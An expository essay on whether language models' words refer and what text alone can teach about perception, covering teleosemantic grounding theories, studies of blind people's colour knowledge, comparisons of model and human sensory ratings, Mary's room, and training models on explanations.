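A defender could say that a speaker needs an intention only to change what a word refers to. A toddler who repeats "Napoleon" has no plan to use the word as earlier speakers did, yet it seems natural to say that it still refers to the emperor. This reply is reasonable, but it sets a very low bar for reference. A program that drew words at random from old newspapers would also produce words with long human histories. If it happened to print "the sand repeats the orange of the sky", there would be as much reason to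 say that "sand" refers there as in the language model's sentence. Anyone who wants to learn something about the model from whether its words refer needs a theory of reference that depends on what happens inside the model.

### The vector grounding problem

The most detailed theory of this kind comes from the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, in a paper on the vector grounding problem that they first circulated in 2023 and published in final form in a journal in February 2026. They ask how the lists of numbers inside a language model could be about things in the world without anyone interpreting them. If those lists have meaning of their own and help to produce the sentence about the sunset, the sentence inherits that meaning.

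Part of their work is to separate five relations that researchers call grounding:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it stands for | "Sunset" and actual sunsets |
| Sensorimotor | A representation and the system's own sensory or motor representations | "Sunset" and a stored image of a red sky |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Sunset" and "evening" |
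| Communicative | Two speakers' interpretations of what they are saying | Friends agreeing that "sunset" means the moment the sun disappears, not the glow afterwards |
| Epistemic | An expression and a store of information | "Sunset" and a table of sunset times |

According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds all connect one representation to another. A stored image of a red sky must already be about the sky to make a word be about the sky, and the same goes for the entries in a table. They count Harnad's own proposal as sensorimotor grounding, so they think it leaves unexplained how sensory representations come to be about things. Harnad could answer that his icons come from the things themselves, through eyes or cameras. Coelho Mollo and Millière would reply that this link to the things does the grounding, and that one should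 ask what kind of link is needed. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

Coelho Mollo and Millière draw their answer from teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain meaning by function. They set two conditions for an internal state to refer to something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing through a suitable chain of causes, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

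Both conditions are easier to see in an animal. Certain cells in the brain's visual cortex fire when there is an edge in front of the eyes. Edges cause the firing, so the firing carries information about edges, as smoke carries information about fire. But every effect carries information about its cause, and smoke doesn't represent anything. Unlike smoke, the cells have a function, which is to detect edges. Evolution kept them because responding to edges helped animals find their way around, just as it kept hearts because they pumped blood. Having a function also means that the cells can be wrong, which smoke can't be. Some optical illusions make them fire where there is no edge, and they then fail to perform their function.

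A language model can meet the information condition indirectly. People saw wet sand turn orange and wrote about it, and their sentences changed the model's weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this with how people think about enriched uranium. Hardly anyone has been near any, but people can still think about it because they learned of it from others who had the right contact with it. On this view, a model depends on people to acquire meaningful states, as a student depends on a teacher, which is different from depending on people to interpret those states.

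#### Feedback from people

The selection condition is harder to meet, because the immediate task of a text-only model is to predict the next token. Its success depends on the text, not on any beach. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a later stage of training changes this. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually show people pairs of its answers and ask which is better. They then train the model to produce answers more like the preferred ones. Factual accuracy is often one of the standards for judging the answers.

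Suppose someone asks a model why wet sand looks orange at sunset. One answer is that the wet surface reflects the sky. Another is that evening light activates a dye in the sand. The judges prefer the first answer, and the training program adjusts the model's weights accordingly. Over many such comparisons, it strengthens internal states that help the model give true answers. Those states persist because of how sand and light behave, so they have acquired the function of carrying information about sand and light. The model can still make mistakes, as the visual cells can, but those mistakes are now about sand and light.

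The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that such a minor stage of training should determine whether there is meaning, since models are already impressive without that stage. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressiveness is irrelevant, because some very simple creatures have internal states with meaning, and a system could produce impressive outputs without having such states.

A more serious difficulty is that judges reward what they believe. If a false answer about the dye sounded convincing, they would prefer it, and training would strengthen the states that produced it. One could therefore say that the states have the function of tracking what judges approve of. For wet sand, tracking approval mostly coincides with tracking the sand itself, since people can check how it behaves and approve of the answer about reflection largely because it is true. The two are more likely to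 differ for "beautiful", since a judge who prefers one explanation of a sunset's beauty may be responding to the sunset, to the fashion in such explanations or just to a well-turned sentence.

#### Prediction alone

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that predicting text can sometimes meet the selection condition without any feedback from people. There are far more possible descriptions than situations, so a model that keeps track of the situation can predict many different descriptions of it more efficiently than one that memorises each description.

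Their best example is Othello-GPT, a small network that researchers trained only on the written moves of Othello games, without the rules or a picture of the board. Other researchers then found directions in its internal numbers that recorded whether each square was empty, held one of the current player's pieces or held one of the opponent's. When they altered those numbers to turn an opponent's piece into the player's own, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, so its predictions evidently depended at least partly on this record.

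Unlike a beach, Othello has a fixed set of squares and strict rules. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this kind of grounding only in limited domains. It might cover the fact that sunset comes before night, which constrains a great many sentences, but it is much less clear that it covers "beautiful". A model can predict where people write that word by tracking what they tend to praise, and a state that does this may represent praise rather than beauty.

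Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves raise a wider version of this worry. The content of a model's states may be partly or wholly alien, because its training rewards success at tasks unlike those that shaped human concepts. If so, the state behind the word "sunset" could be about something in the world, but not exactly what people mean by the word.

#### Why history matters so much

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a strange consequence of the theory. Suppose someone set a model's weights at random and, by an incredible coincidence, they exactly matched those of a trained model. Both models would write the same sentence about the sunset, but only the trained model's words would refer, because the other model has no history to give its states a function. A brief period of further training could begin to supply that history.

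The theory conflicts most sharply with conceptual-role theories here, because they have to treat the two models alike. Someone who finds it absurd that two identical machines could differ in meaning has a reason to reject the theory's whole approach. But the same person may want to say that the models on Earth and its duplicate refer to different suns, and it is hard to see what besides their different histories could make that true.

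#### Images and bodies

Cameras and robot bodies are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Text-only models can meet both conditions without them, and adding another source of input does not by itself give any internal state the right function. In a robot called SayCan, for example, a language model breaks a spoken instruction into steps and separate software carries them out. Nobody trained the language model further on whether the robot succeeded, so attaching it to a body added nothing to what its words refer to.

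Developers trained other robotic systems, such as RT-2, to turn images and instructions directly into movements that achieve a goal. Coelho Mollo and Millière give more recent examples, including Google's Gemini Robotics, and think that such training selects at least some internal states because they help the robot act successfully. A body can therefore strengthen reference if the training uses it.

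Their treatment of CLIP, the model that matches pictures to captions, is less convincing. They doubt that it refers to anything, because its training rewards only correct matches. But a photograph of a boat comes from an actual boat, and a network that detects boats will match more captions correctly. The case for CLIP looks at least as strong as the case for Othello-GPT, whose training rewarded only correct predictions of the next move. If tracking the board counts as a function in Othello-GPT, tracking boats should probably count as one in CLIP.

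Two readers who commented on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary of their paper think the project is misguided from the start. Wolfgang Stegemann objects that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that more complicated causes change nothing in principle. Wojciech Kryszak asks how a language model differs from a simple industrial controller, which engineers also tune until it does its job. Stegemann's objection doesn't count against the theory, which doesn't claim that models understand anything. Kryszak's question is harder to answer, because a controller tuned to keep a room at 20 degrees may well have a state with the function of carrying information about the temperature. If that is enough for meaning, meaning is much more common than most people think.

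### Borrowed meaning

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models get round the grounding problem without solving it. They base this claim on a comparison of two routes from a question to an answer. On the human route, a person consults what others have written and interprets it. On the model's route, the person types a prompt and interprets the string of tokens the model returns. Each route ends in a set of propositions, or claims about how the world is.

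Let h be the situation of the person asking, including what they already know and want to find out. The model's answer is sound if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

which means that every claim in the answer is one that a well-informed person could have drawn from reliable sources. If the model answers the question about wet sand by mentioning both the reflected sky and the dye, the claim about the dye is outside the human set, so the answer is a hallucination. Truth is a separate matter. A hallucination can be true by luck, and a sound answer can be false if reliable sources share a mistake.

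Ambiguous prompts make soundness harder to guarantee. In late June the sun sets in Oslo after half past ten and in Madrid before ten. If people in both cities type "When is sunset today?", the model receives the same prompt. To be safe, it should make only claims that are true in both cities, such as that the sun will set after nine. Formally, these claims are the intersection of the human sets for every situation that could have produced the prompt.

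On this account, experience grounds human language. It gives people a direct connection to the world as well as the indirect one through texts, and a model has no such direct connection. Floridi and his co-authors conclude that a model's apparent grasp of meaning derives from the experience of the people who wrote its training data.

The framework is useful for describing when answers are reliable, but it can't settle whether models refer. By definition, the user takes the last step on the model's route, from tokens to claims, so the framework presupposes that the output gets its meaning from a reader. It also leaves out what happens inside the model, where Coelho Mollo and Millière look for their evidence.

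Both sides agree that a text-only model is connected to the world only through people, and they disagree about whether that can be enough for reference. The uranium example supports Coelho Mollo and Millière, since people borrow the meanings of words from others all the time. But people who have never seen uranium have seen metal and rock and can connect the new word to those, whereas a text-only model has to borrow the meaning of every word. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that this is a substantial difference from the biological case, though they don't think it prevents reference. An opponent would need to explain why borrowing works for most words but fails when every word is borrowed. Harnad would say that such a model has no grounded words to start from, but this assumes that training on text can't ground any.

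### Profiles instead of hooks

Rhee, a physicist, thinks the debate has relied on too simple a picture of reference. Philosophers often describe a word as "hooking onto" a thing, but nobody can inspect such a connection in another person. We judge that people are talking about Paris by whether they can answer questions about it, accept corrections, tell the French city from the one in Texas and return to the topic later. Rhee calls this pattern of use, together with the memories, perceptions and feelings that go with it, a referential profile.

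Language models lack memories, perceptions and feelings, but Rhee thinks they can still take over part of a profile, because people's dealings with the world leave traces in their writing, and training turns those traces into stable relations among numbers. The resulting reference is derivative and depends on language. Rhee cites indirect evidence from studies that found features inside models for particular entities, and directions in the models' activity that relate to emotions.

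This picture suits "beautiful" better than the hook does, because nobody can point to the one thing the word hooks onto, and people judge whether others have mastered it by how they compare, give reasons and respond to disagreement. In the sunset sentence, much of the meaning also comes from how the parts fit together. "Repeats" leads the reader to see the colour of the sand and the colour of the sky as related, although it doesn't name an object on the beach.

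However, a profile alone faces the same objection as a conceptual role, because people on the duplicate planet would have matching profiles for their own sun. Rhee relies on the history of human practice to fix what a profile is about, and so needs an account like Mandelkern and Linzen's or Coelho Mollo and Millière's. Rhee's proposal mainly adds an explanation of how inherited reference could guide what a model does.

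### Reference without understanding

Suppose Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, and "sand" and "orange" refer in the model's sentence. They are careful not to claim that the model would then understand sunsets. The cells that detect edges represent edges, but nobody thinks they understand what an edge is. Reference also isn't enough for meaning as Bender and Koller define it, which is a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate. Even if every word in the sentence about the sunset refers, the sentence may not be anyone's attempt to communicate something.

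Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, argues that language models really understand, rather than simulate understanding. Searle thought that abilities such as recognising faces came from the brain's biology, and that a computer could match them only with difficulty, if at all. Networks now recognise faces very well, and Havlík thinks this undermines Searle's view of understanding too. He also denies that computers handle only form. He argues that a computer must identify a symbol to follow a rule about it, and he regards this identification as a minimal kind of meaning.

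Neither argument is a strong reply to the Chinese room. Searle allowed that a program might give perfect answers, so evidence of better performance doesn't count against his claim that performance isn't enough. The man in the room can also tell the characters apart, but this doesn't help him find out which of them means "hamburger". Havlík is more convincing when he says that there is no agreed test, independent of human judgement, for telling real understanding from a good imitation.

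He also reports the more moderate position of the computer scientist Anders Søgaard. Søgaard argues that understanding language doesn't require consciousness, since people often understand things without being aware of it, and that language models can therefore partly understand language. But he thinks that pointing at things is still a crucial part of understanding, and that this part is harder for models.

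A speaker can refer to a thing without being able to recognize it. Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he argued that his word "elm" still referred to elms because other speakers could tell the two apart. If models borrow reference from other speakers in the same way, the word "orange" in the sunset sentence could refer to orange even if the model had no idea how orange differs from grey, and "beautiful" could refer to beauty even if the model couldn't tell a beautiful sunset from a dull one.

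## How much can descriptions teach about colours, sounds and looks?

A person who can't pick out orange by sight may still know that it lies between red and yellow, that carrots are orange, and that the sky can turn orange at dusk. The philosopher John Locke thought such knowledge would be shallow. He argued that a blind person could learn to call marigolds yellow and still suppose that "yellow" meant how the flowers feel. Psychologists have tested this idea with people blind from birth, who can only have learned about colour from what others say and from their own reasoning.

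### What people born blind know about looks

Some of the best-known early evidence comes from Kelli, a blind girl whom Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described in 1985. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) reports that Kelli knew at four that colours belong to physical things and that only eyes can perceive them. She also knew that her dog was golden and that grass was green. Blind adults know that red is more like orange than like green, so they have not confused colour with texture.

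Blind people could learn how things look in at least two ways. They might memorise what sighted people tell them, such as "flamingos are pink", or they might infer how a thing looks from the kind of thing it is, as anyone can infer that a robin has feathers from knowing that it is a bird. To find out which matters more, Kim and colleagues gave 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or in print. The participants sorted the cards into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour, and the researchers compared which animals each group tended to put together.

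| Sorted by | Agreement between blind and sighted groups | How easily sighted people put their piles into words |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

In the middle column, 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relation. The last column is higher when sighted people used few words for their piles and chose the same ones as each other. They labelled colour piles "white" or "pink" but needed long and varied phrases for shapes. If blind people mainly memorised descriptions, they should have agreed with sighted people most about colour, but they agreed least about it.

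Their mistakes also suggest inference. Half of the blind participants thought that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich has the most different shape, most sighted people chose the parrot and most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Inference was sometimes more accurate than sight. More blind than sighted participants correctly said that sharks have scales, which are too fine to see easily.

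Locke could offer another explanation. Blind people know shapes and textures by touch, so a description of a shape connects to something they have experienced, while "white" connects, for them, only to other words. Kim and colleagues admit that they can't fully rule this out. They also suggest that people may simply not talk much about animals' colours.

Blind people understand colour better when there is a reason for it. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) asked blind and sighted people how likely two things of the same kind were to share a colour. Both groups said that two bananas probably would and, as the National Eye Institute (2021) stresses, they understood why. They also agreed that two stop signs are more likely to match than two cars. Someone who knows what stop signs are for can work this out without having seen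 one.

Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of reasoning in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*. They asked 19 people blind from birth and 59 sighted people how many colours various objects were likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a book of fairy tales and an instruction manual. Both groups expected the fairy tales to have more colours. A sighted participant explained that the fairy-tale books at home were colourful. A blind participant reasoned that such books are for children, and that colours catch a child's attention. The blind participants' answers had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people.

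The same paper reports that in earlier work only half of the blind participants called bananas yellow and polar bears white, while every sighted participant did. Language seems to teach best about looks when it connects with other things the listener knows, which would favour explanations over bare facts. "The sand is orange" is one more fact to memorise, but "the wet sand repeats the orange of the sky" lets a listener who knows about reflection work out that the sand will darken when the sky does.

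Brain imaging suggests that people store colour knowledge in more than one form. Thinking about the red of a rose activates parts of sighted people's visual cortex that also respond when they see colours, according to the review in *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex requires a connection with the language system* (2025). In *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (2020), Xiaoying Wang and colleagues compared sighted and blind people and found that some regions supported knowledge of objects' colours only in the sighted, while a region towards the front of the left temporal lobe supported it in both groups. They concluded that one form of knowledge comes from the senses and the other from language and reasoning. Sighted people have both forms and can use either to answer "What colour is a rose?"

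### How to compare judgements of similarity

A text-only model has even less sensory information than a blind person, who can at least feel the shape of a banana. Researchers often test how much such a model has learned about colours by asking which ones it treats as similar and comparing its answers with people's.

Suppose people rate how alike three colours are, from 0 to 10, and two models do the same. The ratings are invented.

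| Pair | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Orange and green | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Red and green | 1 | 4 | 6 |

One can write each set of ratings as a similarity matrix, a grid with a row and a column for every colour. Each rating appears twice in the grid, and the diagonal only compares colours with themselves, so three colours provide three useful numbers. The next step is to correlate the people's numbers with the model's. Many studies use Spearman's correlation, which depends only on rank order:

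ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. Model A puts the pairs in the same order as people, so every d is 0 and ρ is 1, even though its ratings are much closer together. Model B ranks red and green second, perhaps because they so often appear together in sentences about traffic lights. Two of its ranks are wrong by one place, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 2)/(3 × 8) = 0.5.

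Three pairs are too few for a real test, because a random ordering would match people's ordering one time in six. The sorting experiment used 30 animals, which gave 435 pairs.

Early results with this kind of method were encouraging. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that the relations among colour words inside text-only models partly matched the relations among colours as people perceive them. For *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2024), Raja Marjieh and colleagues gave GPT models text descriptions of sounds, tastes and other stimuli and asked the models to compare them. The answers correlated with people's judgements in all six domains, which suggests that a model can learn that two notes are close together without hearing either.

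### Where learning from text falls short

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models with people on about 4,442 English words, from "flower" to "justice". The human ratings came from two existing collections. In the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on features such as how good or bad the thing is, how exciting it is and how easy it is to imagine. In the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience each thing through six senses, including the sense of what is happening inside the body, and through actions of five parts of the body.

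The researchers gave nearly the same instructions to GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which they class as text-only, and to GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which they say also learned from images. At first they kept getting replies that the model had no body and couldn't experience anything, so they asked instead how much humans experience each thing.

The models' ratings matched people's closely for feelings, but much less closely for the senses and movement. GPT-3.5's ratings of how good or bad things are correlated at 0.90 with people's. In a stricter test, the researchers checked whether each model's ratings matched an individual person's as closely as two people's ratings match each other, for every feature.

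| Type of feature | Comparisons | Model agreed about as well as another person |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor, such as good or bad | 28 | 16 |
| Senses | 24 | 4 |
| Movement | 20 | 2 |

All six of the successes for senses and movement belonged to GPT-4. Hearing was its weakest sense by a wide margin.

Xu and colleagues also compared whole patterns of similarity. "Pasta" and "roses" might both score high for smell, but people find pasta more like noodles when they also consider its look and taste. So the researchers treated each word's ratings as a list of numbers, measured the distances between words, and correlated the models' distances with people's. Agreement was again lower for the senses than for the non-sensorimotor features. For movement, it was much lower still in the GPT models, but in the Google models it was no worse than for the senses.

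Movement may be hard to learn from text because people rarely describe it, for example by writing down which muscles they use to pick a flower. Alternatively, understanding movement may depend on having a body in a way that understanding colour does not. Xu and colleagues mention both possibilities, but their data don't distinguish between them.

#### Did pictures help?

To estimate what images add, the researchers first measured how strongly people's ratings of each feature correlated with their ratings of vision. The correlation was 0.69 for how easy something is to imagine and 0.01 for taste. GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 was largest for the features most closely tied to vision, as expected if images had helped it. Closeness to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in that lead across features, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's lead over PaLM 2.

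This is suggestive, but the companies changed much more than the images between models and haven't published the details. Xu and colleagues also report that a later model, DeepSeek-V3, did about as well as GPT-4, which they take as support for their main result. But DeepSeek-V3 is text-only, so its performance also suggests that a model can reach GPT-4's level without pictures.

Researchers disagree even about whether GPT-4 learned from pictures. Hauptman and colleagues, who asked it their question about colourful objects, describe the version they used as trained exclusively on text. Its answers correlated at 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people. If Xu and colleagues are right that GPT-4 also learned from pictures, that result is weaker evidence of what language alone can teach. When asked about instruction manuals, GPT-4 began its answer with "Most I've seen", though it had never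 handled one. People use that phrase to report experience, and a model can learn to write it from their reports.

### Newer models

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and more recent ones do better on ratings. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. It used a different set of human ratings of how strongly 751 nouns relate to colour, taste, emotion and eleven other dimensions. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's, compared with an estimated 0.89 between two groups of people. Larger models generally did better.

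The same models did far worse when they had to choose what to mention. Chlapanis and colleagues gave them 293 abstract nouns and asked for the first four properties or situations that came to mind for each. They sorted the answers into four types: the senses and movement, emotions and inner states, social life, and verbal association. They then compared the mix of types that each word drew from models and from people. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37, while the estimated correlation between two groups of people was about 0.97. In a second experiment with other words, the figures were 0.33 and 0.91. Models gave more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did, and larger models were not reliably better.

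This matters for "beautiful", which is a fairly abstract word. The results suggest that a model might answer much as people do when asked directly how far beauty involves emotion, yet leave emotion out when writing freely about a beautiful thing. The ability to take images as input doesn't seem to fix this, since the leading models in the test all have it.

A low score on ratings may also exaggerate what a model lacks. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini's ratings of how much people experience things by sight were almost uncorrelated with human ratings (−0.08). After they trained the model further on people's ratings of some words, its ratings of new words had correlations above 0.8 for seven of the eleven senses and body parts. For "shouter", the original model rated all the senses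 and body parts fairly similarly, while the retrained one gave high ratings for hearing and the mouth, as people do.

This training gave the model no new sights or sounds. Much of what it needed must already have come from its earlier training, and it learned from the ratings how to use that information in this task. The improvement was narrow, though. When Wu and colleagues instead trained the model on questions and answers about the senses, its ratings did not improve on five of the eleven scales. Taste remained difficult even after training on ratings, with a correlation of 0.56.

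### Do vision and language models end up alike?

Text describes the same world that cameras record, so a language model and a vision model might organise it in similar ways even if they are trained separately. Huh, Cheung and colleagues propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Their evidence is that as vision models and language models get larger, they become more alike in which things they represent as similar.

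The first number in one kind of embedding has nothing to do with the first number in the other, so researchers often compare neighbours instead. Suppose a vision model places our sunset photograph closest to pictures of a sunrise, a beach at noon and an orange desert. A language model receives only the captions, and places the sunset's caption closest to those for the sunrise, the beach and a harbour at dusk. The two models share two of the three neighbours, which gives a score of 0.67. Their alignment is the average score over a large set of captioned pictures.

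Later work has supported the hypothesis in a weaker form. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) found that the structure shared by vision and language models also reflects fine distinctions that people make. After other researchers questioned whether alignment keeps rising in newer language models, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) found that it does, as long as the captions are clean and informative. But a vision model and a language model are still much less alike than two models of the same kind.

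The condition about captions matters because a caption such as "Evening, day 3" gives a language model little information for placing the picture near other sunsets, however much it has learned about evenings. A score based on neighbours can also be high because both models separate beaches from bowls of soup, even if neither could help anyone choose the better of two beaches.

The scores can mislead. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* notes that the number and width of a network's layers can affect them. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared only language models and found that models with random weights scored 0.864 with each other on a similarity measure called CKA, while trained models scored 0.612. The untrained models had learned nothing, so their similarity came from their shared design. This is less of a problem when comparing vision and language models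 with different designs, but it shows why a score needs a baseline.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) provides better evidence because it tests what the shared structure does. For each word, the researchers found the direction in a model's internal numbers that most increases its tendency to produce that word. The directions in language models and vision models largely matched after a rotation, as two maps of a city match once you turn one the right way up. The researchers then took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to one region of an image inside a vision-language model. The model named the new object in that region and nowhere else. This suggests that what the first model had learned about a word from text was similar enough to what the second had learned about a visible thing to be used in its place.

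### Mary's room

The philosopher Frank Jackson described a more extreme case in 1982. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, learning from black-and-white books and screens. She knows every physical fact about colour and colour vision, including what happens in people's brains when they look at a ripe tomato. One day she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson thought it obvious that she then learns what it is like to see red. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded that some facts are not physical.

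His conclusion is about the nature of the mind, but his premise matters for learning from descriptions, because if he is right about Mary, even a perfect description leaves something out.

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow replied that Mary gains abilities rather than facts. She can now recognise red at a glance, remember it and imagine it, and no book could have given her those skills, just as no book can teach someone to ride a bicycle. This explains why reading isn't enough, and it does so without assuming that anything non-physical exists. But a person looking at a very specific shade of red seems to know what seeing it is like, even if they couldn't imagine it or pick it out a minute later.

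Earl Conee suggested that Mary gains acquaintance, a direct contact with the experience that is neither a fact nor a skill. Someone can read everything about Paris and still not know the city as a visitor does. A critic can ask why acquaintance should count as knowledge if Mary learns no facts from it.

Other philosophers accept that Mary learns a truth but deny that it is a new fact. They compare her to someone who knows Venus as the evening star and learns to think of it as the morning star too. Mary already knew about the experience of red under a scientific description, and now she can also think of it as "this". Jackson's defenders ask what makes the new way of thinking so different from the old one, other than some feature of the experience that her books left out.

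Daniel Dennett rejected the intuition. In his version, someone tries to trick Mary by showing her a bright blue banana as her first coloured object. She isn't fooled, because she knows exactly how yellow and blue things affect people's nervous systems and can tell which effect this one is having on her. Dennett thinks we expect her to be surprised only because we imagine someone who knows a great deal, when she is supposed to know everything. But even if she would spot the trick, she may not have known beforehand what blue would be like. Jackson later gave up his conclusion about the mind.

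### What experiments can settle about Mary

Neither blind people nor language models are in Mary's position. Many blind people don't know the standard colour of a banana, and a model that has read far more than any person doesn't have every physical fact. People also disagree about whether a model has any experiences to compare with Mary's.

More accurate models wouldn't remove the difficulty. All sides can accept that Mary, before leaving her room, could say exactly how similar people find any two colours, because this is one of the things she has studied. A text-only model whose similarity ratings correlated perfectly with people's would therefore be consistent with Jackson's original view and with every reply to it.

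Experiments can give us more evidence on whether a description would help Mary to identify colours once she could see them. Suppose she knows people's ratings from the example above, and she leaves the room and finds unlabelled patches of red, orange and green. Two patches look alike and the third looks unlike both, so the third must be green. Of the other two, the one that looks slightly more like green must be orange. This works only because the three ratings differ. If red and orange were equally unlike green, she couldn't tell from the ratings which was which.

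Research on the rotation suggests that such matching can work on a large scale, but the researchers first fitted the rotation on some words whose counterparts in the other model they already knew. For Mary, this would be like learning the names of a few colours by sight and working out the rest from what she had read. Harnad's dictionary learner likewise learns some words from experience and the others from descriptions. Neither case shows whether Mary knew in advance what seeing orange would be like, because she can start matching only once she is looking at the patches.

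## What does an explanation add to a label in training?

Once Mary is looking at the coloured patches, what she has read helps her tell them apart. A network that receives photographs might similarly use people's words to learn which features of a picture are the reason for its label.

Suppose someone sorts photographs into "beautiful" and "not beautiful". Every photograph labelled beautiful has warm light, a symmetrical composition and an uncluttered frame, and every other photograph has none of these. If each feature is either present or absent, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of photograph. A rule for judging beauty needs a yes or a no for each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The labels give the answer for only two kinds, the photographs with all three features and those with none. The answers for the other six kinds can be yes or no, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit the labels. These include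 "beautiful if the light is warm", "beautiful if the composition is symmetrical" and "beautiful if exactly one or all three of the features are present".

Adding any number of labeled photographs with all three features or none of them would leave the same 64 rules. Now suppose the person who chose the labels adds, "It depends only on the light." Only four of the 256 rules fit that explanation: always yes, always no, yes if the light is warm, and yes if it isn't. The labels rule out three of those, which leaves one. To narrow the rules to one from labels alone, a learner would need a labeled photograph of each of the six missing kinds, such as a cluttered, lopsided scene in warm light.

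People's explanations are rarely so exact, and small differences in wording matter a great deal:

| What the person adds to the labels | Rules that still fit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 64 |
| "The light makes a difference" | 60 |
| "Warm light is enough" | 8 |
| "It depends only on the light" | 1 |

The second row eliminates only the four remaining rules that ignore the light. An ordinary comment such as "It is beautiful because of the warm light" could mean any of the last three. The sentence about the dark boat is just as vague because it leaves open whether the sunset would be dull without the boat.

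The learner must also be able to detect warm light already, just as indirect grounding works only for someone who already understands the words in the description. It couldn't learn this from these photographs, because the warm light always appears with symmetry and an uncluttered frame. It would need other pictures in which the three features don't always appear together.

### Inputs, targets and priors

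*When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) sets out three ways to train a model on explanations.

| Role of the explanation | How training uses it |
|---|---|
| Input | The model receives the photograph and the sentence, and predicts the label |
| Target | The model receives the photograph, and predicts the label and the sentence |
| Prior | The sentence changes which rules the training favours, for example through a penalty for relying on symmetry |

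The third role is easiest to follow in symbols. Let X be the photographs, Y their labels and θ the model's weights. Training looks for the weights that make

p(Y | X, θ) × p(θ)

as large as possible. The first factor measures how well the weights predict the labels. The second is the prior, which measures how strongly the training favours those weights before it takes any labels into account. In the example, the first factor is 1 for 64 rules and 0 for the other 192. A prior based on the sentence is zero for all but four rules, and only one rule has a positive value for both factors. Somebody, or some other program, has to translate the sentence into a prior, and Hase and Bansal call this step interpretation.

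Using explanations as inputs creates a practical problem. If a person has to write "It is beautiful because..." for every new photograph, the person has already given the answer. Hase and Bansal therefore had their system look up explanations that belonged to other examples. One part of the system estimates how relevant each stored explanation e is to a new example x. Another part predicts the label y with the help of each of the most relevant ones, and the system averages the predictions:

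p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, e) × p(e | x).

For a new photograph, the system might retrieve a comment about light with a weight of 0.7 and a comment about symmetry with a weight of 0.3. If the probability of "beautiful" is 0.9 given the first comment and 0.4 given the second, the final probability is (0.7 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.4) = 0.75.

### Explanations as inputs

Hase and Bansal tested this system on an invented task in which a model classifies sequences of 20 whole numbers. For example, all sequences that begin with 962 share the explanation "962, 80, 40, 17, 27". If the second number in such a sequence is 1, the answer is yes when the sequence contains more 80s than 40s. If it is 2, the answer is yes when the sequence contains more 17s than 27s. Sequences that begin with another number have their own explanation, with other numbers to count.

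The training set had 5,000 sequences and 500 different opening numbers, so the model had only ten sequences from which to work out what each opening number meant. RoBERTa, a language model released in 2019, got less than 65% of new sequences right without explanations, where guessing would get 50%. It got more than 95% right when it could look up explanations from the training set. Ten times as many training sequences without explanations raised its accuracy only to 87%, so explanations helped more than extra labels on this task.

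The system relied on the opening number to find the right explanation. Removing that number from the sequences reduced accuracy from 98.6% to 54.7%. Photographs don't come with such a number, so the system would have to learn which explanations apply to which photographs. A comment about the light on one beach might apply to another beach but not to a portrait.

In another experiment, which is closer to the problem of the 64 rules, Hase and Bansal arranged the training data so that both comparisons always gave the same answer. Whenever a sequence had more 80s than 40s, it also had more 17s than 27s. In the test, the two comparisons often gave different answers. The explanations didn't help the model choose the right comparison. Its accuracy was about 75%, which is what it would get by answering yes whenever either comparison came out as yes.

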